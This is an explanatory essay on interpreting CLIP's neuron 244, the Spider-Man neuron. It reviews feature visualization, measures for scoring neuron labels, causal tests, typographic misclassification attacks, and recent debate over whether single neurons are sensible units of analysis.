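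These tricks are a problem for an auditor who doesn't trust the company that built a model. OpenAI had no obvious reason to disguise neuron 244, so a further experiment on an unmodified InceptionV1 is more relevant. Geirhos and colleagues compared each layer's response to an optimized image of, say, a cat with its response to real photographs of cats. A score of 1 meant the responses were as similar as those to two photographs of the same category, and 0 meant they were as similar as those to photographs of different categories. The score was roughly 0 through the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

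So an optimized image of a cat seems to activate the cat neuron through different processing than a real photograph does. The optimized image may still look like a cat, and the experiment covered only the last layer of one model, so it doesn't show that the optimized images for neuron 244 have the wrong subject. But it does make them poor evidence of how a real photograph of Spider-Man produces a high activation in CLIP.

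The study also includes a mathematical argument against relying on peaks. Suppose we know a neuron's highest and lowest activations, f_max and f_min, and the images that produce them. For any other image x, we could ignore those images and simply guess the midpoint. The error could never be more than half the range:

|f(x) − (f_max + f_min)/2| ≤ (f_max − f_min)/2

Geirhos and colleagues proved that knowing the two images doesn't guarantee a better prediction. For any rule that predicts activations from the images, there is a possible neuron with the same two images for which the rule is wrong by at least half the range on some input. Knowing the images also doesn't guarantee a correct answer to the easier question of whether an activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

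The theorem describes a worst case, and trained neurons are presumably more regular than it requires. The people in the 2020 experiment did much better than chance after seeing only extreme images. But the theorem rules out a general guarantee, so researchers have to test for each neuron whether the images that fire it most show what it detects. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always alongside other methods such as dataset examples.

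More recent evidence is mixed. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applies feature visualization to a model that predicts brain activity. For a brain region known to respond to faces, repeated runs produced face-like images. But the image with the highest activation was not clearly the most face-like, so the researchers recommend choosing a representative image by eye from several runs.

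That gives a clearer picture, but it also lets the researcher's expectations influence it. Goh and colleagues similarly selected the visualization that best illustrated each neuron in their overview. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds that the restrictions researchers design to keep optimized images legible may introduce their own biases.

For these reasons, the optimized images of neuron 244 are only supporting evidence. These concerns hardly affect the evidence from photographs, drawings and rendered words, because researchers ran those through the model directly.

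### Testing the label

Even a perfectly representative set of top images would fit more than one description of the neuron. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which compares 18 measures for scoring a description of a neuron, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) illustrate this with six pictures: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Suppose a neuron fires only for the dogs and the cat. "Pet" and "animal" both fit all three pictures that fire it, so we can't choose between them by looking only at those pictures. If we instead check only whether the pictures that match a description fire the neuron, "pet" and "dog" both get a perfect score.

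In Goh and colleagues' terms, a test that uses only pictures that fire the neuron measures precision, and a test that uses only pictures that match the description measures recall. Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms because they treat the description as a prediction of when the neuron will fire.

Researchers ran two checks on 18 measures of how well a description fits a neuron. In one, they randomly removed half of the labels for a concept, to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other, they added random labels until there were twice as many, to imitate one that is too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score both times. Only five passed, including the correlation between the labels and the neuron's activations. Checking only the most strongly activating inputs never detected the extra labels.

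Another of the five, intersection over union, divides the number of images that both fire the neuron and show the concept by the number that do either. In the invented collection, the label "Spider-Man" gets a perfect score on the top 20 images. Its intersection over union is 20 out of 100, or 20%, if only very high activations count as firing. If moderate activations count too, it is 80 out of 2,040, or about 4%. From either score, a researcher could tell that the label summarizes the neuron poorly.

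These results cast more doubt on the neuron's name than on the observations behind it. Neuron 244 does fire for Spider-Man, but a picture of Spider-Man is also a picture of a superhero. To rule out the label "superhero", researchers need pictures of other superheroes that don't fire the neuron, and a list of the images that fire it most can't include those.

Researchers keep to the top images partly because checking every image is expensive. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimated that it would cost about $600 to have three people check one description of one neuron against every image in a standard collection. The study's crowd workers also gave the wrong answer about 13% of the time. In the invented collection, where 100 images show Spider-Man, one person with that error rate would report him in about 130,000 images that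 don't.

The researchers showed people the most informative images more often, corrected for this in the calculation, and combined several ratings in a way that allows for errors. This cut the cost about 150-fold, so a study of neuron 244 across its whole activation range should be affordable.

Some researchers still judge neurons by the images that activate them most. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) ranked 50,000 images for each neuron and gave the top 20 to an AI model, which judged whether a single visual feature explained them all. The paper also validated this approach with a separate prediction task. An AI judge is cheaper than a human one, but if it sees only the top 20 images, it also can't tell how the neuron responds to the rest.

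*Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests labels on new images. Its system groups the images that most activate a neuron, proposes labels for each group, and uses an image generator to make pictures of each label. It then measures how often those pictures activate the neuron. For one neuron, the system proposed both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Pictures of curly coats activated it 98% of the time, compared with 26% for pictures of beards.

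In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, labels from earlier methods activated their neurons between 45% and 58% of the time, compared with about 86% for the new method. The new method's score is high partly because it discards labels that fail this test. The earlier methods' scores suggest that a label drawn from a neuron's top images often fails on new examples.

The same test would be easy to run on neuron 244 with generated pictures of Spider-Man. It would show whether such pictures reliably fire the neuron, which a ranking of top images cannot show. But Oikarinen, Yan and Weng found that tests on generated images favor descriptions that are too narrow. If the neuron detects spiders and Spider-Man's villains as well as Spider-Man, the description "Spider-Man" could pass easily and still be incomplete.

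## Whether the neuron stands for Spider-Man and whether the model uses it

Even a complete list of the images that activate neuron 244 would not settle how to describe a neuron that responds to spiders, a superhero and several words. It also would not show whether CLIP's matching of images and captions depends on the neuron.

### Three readings of the same responses

The neuron might detect Spider-Man himself and respond to spiders only because they suggest him. It might respond to anything people associate with Spider-Man, including spiders, villains and Peter Parker, and respond more strongly the more closely people associate it with him. Goh and colleagues prefer this "topic" reading. Or the neuron might represent two separate subjects, an animal and a superhero, because both have "spider" in their names.

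The shared-word reading comes from a pattern Goh and colleagues noticed in other CLIP neurons. Neurons that responded to several subjects often had a suspicious link between them. One neuron responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another to actors and velociraptors. The team called these neurons "conjoined" because the subjects overlap superficially in one form, here the spelling, and the neuron's response then spreads in several directions. They also describe an angel neuron that fires for the words "Los Angeles" and for California on a map. California doesn't look like an angel, so the response has spread well beyond the shared letters.

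They suggested several causes for the overlap. It could be left over from early training, when the model couldn't yet tell the words apart. The words might still be hard to tell apart in some cases, such as in very large type. Sharing a neuron might also save space. They didn't rule out coincidence, since each subject has so many forms that some are likely to overlap by chance.

Goh and colleagues did not describe neuron 244 as conjoined, so calling it that is an inference. The idea also fits imperfectly, because Philip and Philadelphia have little in common except their spelling, while Spider-Man has a spider on his chest and got his powers from a spider bite. Captions would probably link him to spiders even if he had a different name.

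The cat and car neuron in InceptionV1 shows how hard it is to tell whether a neuron responds to two subjects or to one feature they share. Goh and colleagues, including Cammarata, labelled it OR(cat, car), meaning that either subject can fire it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Cammarata says that the best-known examples of unrelated subjects sharing a neuron in vision models are errors. He now thinks that the neuron responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report. The label OR(spider, Spider-Man) would be open to a similar doubt, because the emblem and the web pattern on the costume could be the shared feature.

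Cammarata also proposes that such neurons could form through recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing and comes to detect related things. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy", then came to detect "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata traces the idea to a "forgotten subsection" of the 2021 article, apparently the one on conjoined neurons. Neuron 244 could have started with spiders, then spread to Spider-Man and later to Peter Parker. If so, it could have begun with a shared word and developed through associations. Testing this would require copies of CLIP saved during training.

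### Images that would separate the readings

The three readings predict different responses to images that are easy to make:

| Test image | Character | Associations | Two subjects joined by a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| The costume with its emblem and web pattern erased | High | Somewhat lower than the full costume | High |
| The words "Peter Parker" | High | Fairly high | High only if the superhero half has spread beyond the word "spider" |
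| Spiders unrelated to the character, such as a tarantula in an anatomy book | Low | Low to moderate | About as high as the costume |
| The word "tarantula" | Low | Low to moderate | High only if the animal half has spread beyond the word "spider" |

The unrelated spiders are the most useful test. If a tarantula in an anatomy book activates the neuron as strongly as the costume does, the neuron doesn't mainly represent Spider-Man. The altered costume tests whether the neuron just detects spiders, including the one on his chest. If so, erasing the emblem and web pattern should remove most of the response.

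For images of words, a researcher would also have to correct for what all images of text have in common. Goh and colleagues did this when they compared words by subtracting the model's average activations over images of 10,000 English words, and the same correction would work here.

The published responses fit a neuron that responds to things associated with Spider-Man better than one that detects only the character. But a conjoined neuron, with one half for spiders and one for superheroes, would also produce them if its superhero half had broadened to include related things. We can't tell whether the association or the conjoined description is better without activation values for spiders unrelated to Spider-Man.

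### How one neuron changes a caption's score

A neuron could respond to Spider-Man perfectly and still have little effect on which caption CLIP prefers. Goh and colleagues worked out an approximate formula for that effect. If we ignore where things are in the image, the score for an image and a caption is roughly

x_img · W · x_text = Σ_k x_k (W x_text)_k

divided by the lengths of the two lists x_img and x_text. Here x_img holds the activations of the 2,560 neurons, x_text is the caption's embedding, and W is a fixed matrix. Multiplying W by x_text gives one weight per neuron for that caption, and each neuron adds its activation times its weight.

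Suppose, using invented numbers, that neuron 244 has an activation of 4, and its weight is 0.5 for the caption "Spider-Man" and −0.1 for "a sailing boat". It then adds 2 to the Spider-Man caption's total and subtracts 0.4 from the sailing boat caption's total. Setting the neuron to zero would remove both terms, but the same caption might still have the higher total, because the other 2,559 neurons also contribute.

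The formula is approximate because the attention pooling weights each position in the image, and a change in one neuron can alter those weights. Goh and colleagues called the approximation "somewhat extreme" but thought it captured the right structure.

"Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks" used the formula to find which neurons contribute to captions about emotions. The main ones were a success neuron and a grumpy neuron for "I feel jealous", and a relaxed neuron and a grumpy neuron for "bored". For each emotion shown, the paper then checked the result by running a blank image through the vision side, artificially raising the activation of the top neuron, and confirming that the score of the matching emotion word went up.

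This is direct evidence that a single neuron in this part of the model can change a caption's score in the predicted direction. But a blank image contains nothing that could outweigh the neuron's effect, and raising an activation doesn't show how the model's output would change without the neuron. The article also doesn't report the size of the effect. A stronger test for neuron 244 would set its activation to zero on real pictures of Spider-Man and compare the change in the score for "Spider-Man" with the change for "Batman".

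The simple ImageNet classifier that relied on neuron 244 to identify barn spiders is weaker evidence than it first appears. Goh and colleagues designed it to use only three neurons per category on average so that they could inspect all its weights, and a classifier with so few neurons has to rely heavily on each one. The right category was among its top five predictions only 56.4% of the time, so CLIP's other neurons evidently hold a lot of information that the classifier didn't use.

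### Misclassification caused by added text

Words added to a photograph can also change how CLIP classifies it, as in the "iPod" example. Goh and colleagues measured how often this works on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They added short text at the same eight places in each photograph and counted a success when the target category became CLIP's top guess. Before they added any text, CLIP classified 74.2% of the photographs correctly.

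| Added text | Target category | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 46.5% |
| $$$ | piggy bank | 36.4% |

The text changed only about 7% to 8% of the pixels. The team found three of these attacks, "trash", "meow" and "$$$", by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. They found "shark" by trying the names of ImageNet categories.

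OpenAI attributed the piggy bank result to neuron 1330, a finance neuron that responds to both piggy banks and "$$$". The explanation is plausible, and the team's success in finding attacks by looking at neurons supports it. But adding "$$$" to a photograph of a dog changes many activations at once, so the mistake alone doesn't show that neuron 1330 was responsible. To isolate the neuron's effect, researchers would have to leave the text in the picture, set neuron 1330 to zero, and see whether the model went back to "dog".

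If someone wrote "spider" on a photograph and the model then chose a spider category, that would show that the word affects the model's choice, but not that neuron 244 is responsible. The classifier also has to choose from a fixed list of categories, so when it chooses "iPod" for a picture of an apple with "iPod" written on it, the model may still have detected the apple.

### Ten other neurons in the same layer

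Bocini's 2025 thesis comes closer to the missing test, though it did not test neuron 244 itself. Bocini changed the activations of ten other neurons in the same layer and measured how far the image's embedding moved.

Each neuron received four scores between 0 and 1:

- **Selectivity** is roughly the chance that a random picture of the neuron's subject fires it more than a random picture of something else.
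- **Causal impact** is how much the embedding moves when the neuron's activation changes.
- **Robustness** is how steady the activation stays when noise, shuffled pieces or small adversarial changes alter a picture that people can still recognize.
- **Human recognition** is how often people name the subject of images that fire the neuron strongly, including synthetic ones. The 110 participants typed two nouns for what they saw.

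To measure causal impact, Bocini took about 30 pictures of the neuron's subject and calculated the embedding E normally, then with the neuron set to zero (E_0) and with its activation doubled (E_2). The raw score is the average relative shift:

C_raw = ½ ( mean of ‖E_0 − E‖ / ‖E‖ + mean of ‖E_2 − E‖ / ‖E‖ )

The final score is C = 1 − exp(−C_raw), which keeps it below 1. Bocini also reran the calculation with the activation unchanged and excluded pictures whose embedding differed from the original, so the shifts should reflect the intervention rather than a coding error.

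| Neuron's subject | Causal impact | Robustness | Human recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion model | 0.310 | 0.067 | 0.440 |
| Trump | 0.279 | 0.239 | 0.613 |
| Fire | 0.216 | 0.377 | 0.871 |
| Arabic alphabet | 0.207 | 0.478 | 0.252 |
| Puppies | 0.198 | 0.040 | 0.204 |
| Raised hand | 0.177 | 0.234 | 0.840 |
| Droplets | 0.157 | 0.313 | 0.634 |
| Sailboat | 0.136 | 0.161 | 0.834 |
| Australia | 0.102 | 0.314 | 0.328 |
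| Mushrooms | 0.084 | 0.168 | 0.776 |

Selectivity was 0.999 or 1.000 for all ten neurons, while causal impact ranged from 0.084 to 0.310. Converted back, those impact scores mean the embedding moved by about 9% of its length for the mushroom neuron and 37% for the fashion model neuron. So neurons that separate their subject from other images almost equally well can differ about fourfold in how much they affect the model's output, though even 9% is a noticeable shift for one neuron out of 2,560.

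The causal score measures how far the embedding moves but not in which direction, so a large shift on pictures of fashion models doesn't show that the embedding moved away from captions about fashion models. Bocini also didn't compare the ten neurons with randomly chosen ones, and their selectivity is near-perfect partly because he looked for highly selective neurons.

For the Trump neuron, people recognized Trump in 64% to 66% of cases after noise, shuffling or small adversarial changes, but no one recognized him in the synthetic images, which activated the neuron most strongly. The program that made the synthetic images used few restrictions beyond small random shifts. Microscope's visualizations were more heavily regularized, and Bocini notes that such images are easier to interpret but often produce lower activations. I take the failure to recognize Trump in the synthetic images as evidence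 that the image with the highest activation needn't be recognizable, not as evidence against the neuron's label.

Bocini also averaged selectivity, causal impact and robustness to test whether the average predicted human recognition. The correlation across the ten neurons was 0.33 (p = 0.347), so chance alone would produce one at least that strong about a third of the time. The rounded scores in the thesis's table give a correlation of about 0.09. The thesis also reports a strong trade-off between causal impact and robustness, with a correlation of −0.76, but the table gives about 0.02, and I wouldn't rely on either reported correlation.

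The human recognition score may also underrate neurons that respond to a topic. Someone who sees a kangaroo will probably type "kangaroo" rather than "Australia". If neuron 244 responds to things associated with Spider-Man, it could also get a low score, since few people would type "Spider-Man" for a picture of a garden spider.

### Whether single neurons are the right unit

All of this assumes that a single neuron is a sensible thing to study. CLIP can often recognize San Francisco, and sometimes the neighborhood, without a neuron for the city. OpenAI reported that San Francisco didn't break down neatly into neurons such as "California" and "city" either. The team suspected that the model represents the city as a direction, meaning a combination of activations across many neurons, or as something more complex.

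Other researchers had already questioned whether selective neurons matter. In *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos trained image classifiers with a penalty for neurons that responded selectively to one category. One network became over 2% more accurate. A network can evidently do well with much less selectivity, though the selective neurons in an ordinary network may still be useful.

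By then, many researchers also believed that networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, an idea called superposition. They turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that re-express a model's activations as a larger set of features, only a few of them active at once. The belief is still common. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) assumes from the start that each neuron contributes to several features, depending on the context. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image classifier, explanations based on neurons were less complete and harder to interpret than explanations based on the main directions in which activations vary.

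Several studies from 2026 support treating single neurons as units of analysis, mostly in language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B matches verbs to subjects, for example choosing "are" after "The parents". They picked a small set of neurons, replaced the activations of all the others with their averages, and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of that preference, similar to the number of sparse autoencoder features needed. They found similar results in two Gemma 2 models.

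Part of the improvement came from measuring activations right after the nonlinear step inside a layer, which gave sets about 100 times smaller than measuring the layer's outputs did. The researchers think this is because that step acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. Neuron 244's activation also comes right after such a step, the ReLU, so the same argument may apply to it.

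Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with newer architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves and estimated that roughly 90% of the halves had one main function. He calls the audits preliminary and says the figure depends on how far into the weak activations one looks.

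Critics think the Goodfire researcher claims too much. Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a technical companion to the essay, supports it with more systematic tests. In one test on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, keeping only the most active 7.8% of certain neurons for each piece of text raised the model's prediction error by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open language models needed to stay within the same rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model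 to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed grew about twentyfold. So even if each neuron is easy to describe, a full account of one prediction can involve a great many of them.

The most useful idea for neuron 244 comes from Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looks at what a neuron adds to a language model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

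Neuron 244 might similarly raise the score of captions containing "spider", whether the picture shows an animal or a superhero. Since the model is public, anyone can use Goh and colleagues' formula to calculate the neuron's weights for captions such as "a spider", "Spider-Man", "Peter Parker" and "a tarantula". If only the captions containing "spider" had high weights, the shared word would best describe what the neuron does in the model, even if the images that activate it seem connected by many associations.

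Shone and Dunlap also found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. If CLIP is similar, it might still match Spider-Man with his name after neuron 244 is set to zero. That wouldn't prove that the neuron is unused, because other neurons could serve the same function. Researchers would have to switch off neuron 244 and those neurons together to find out.
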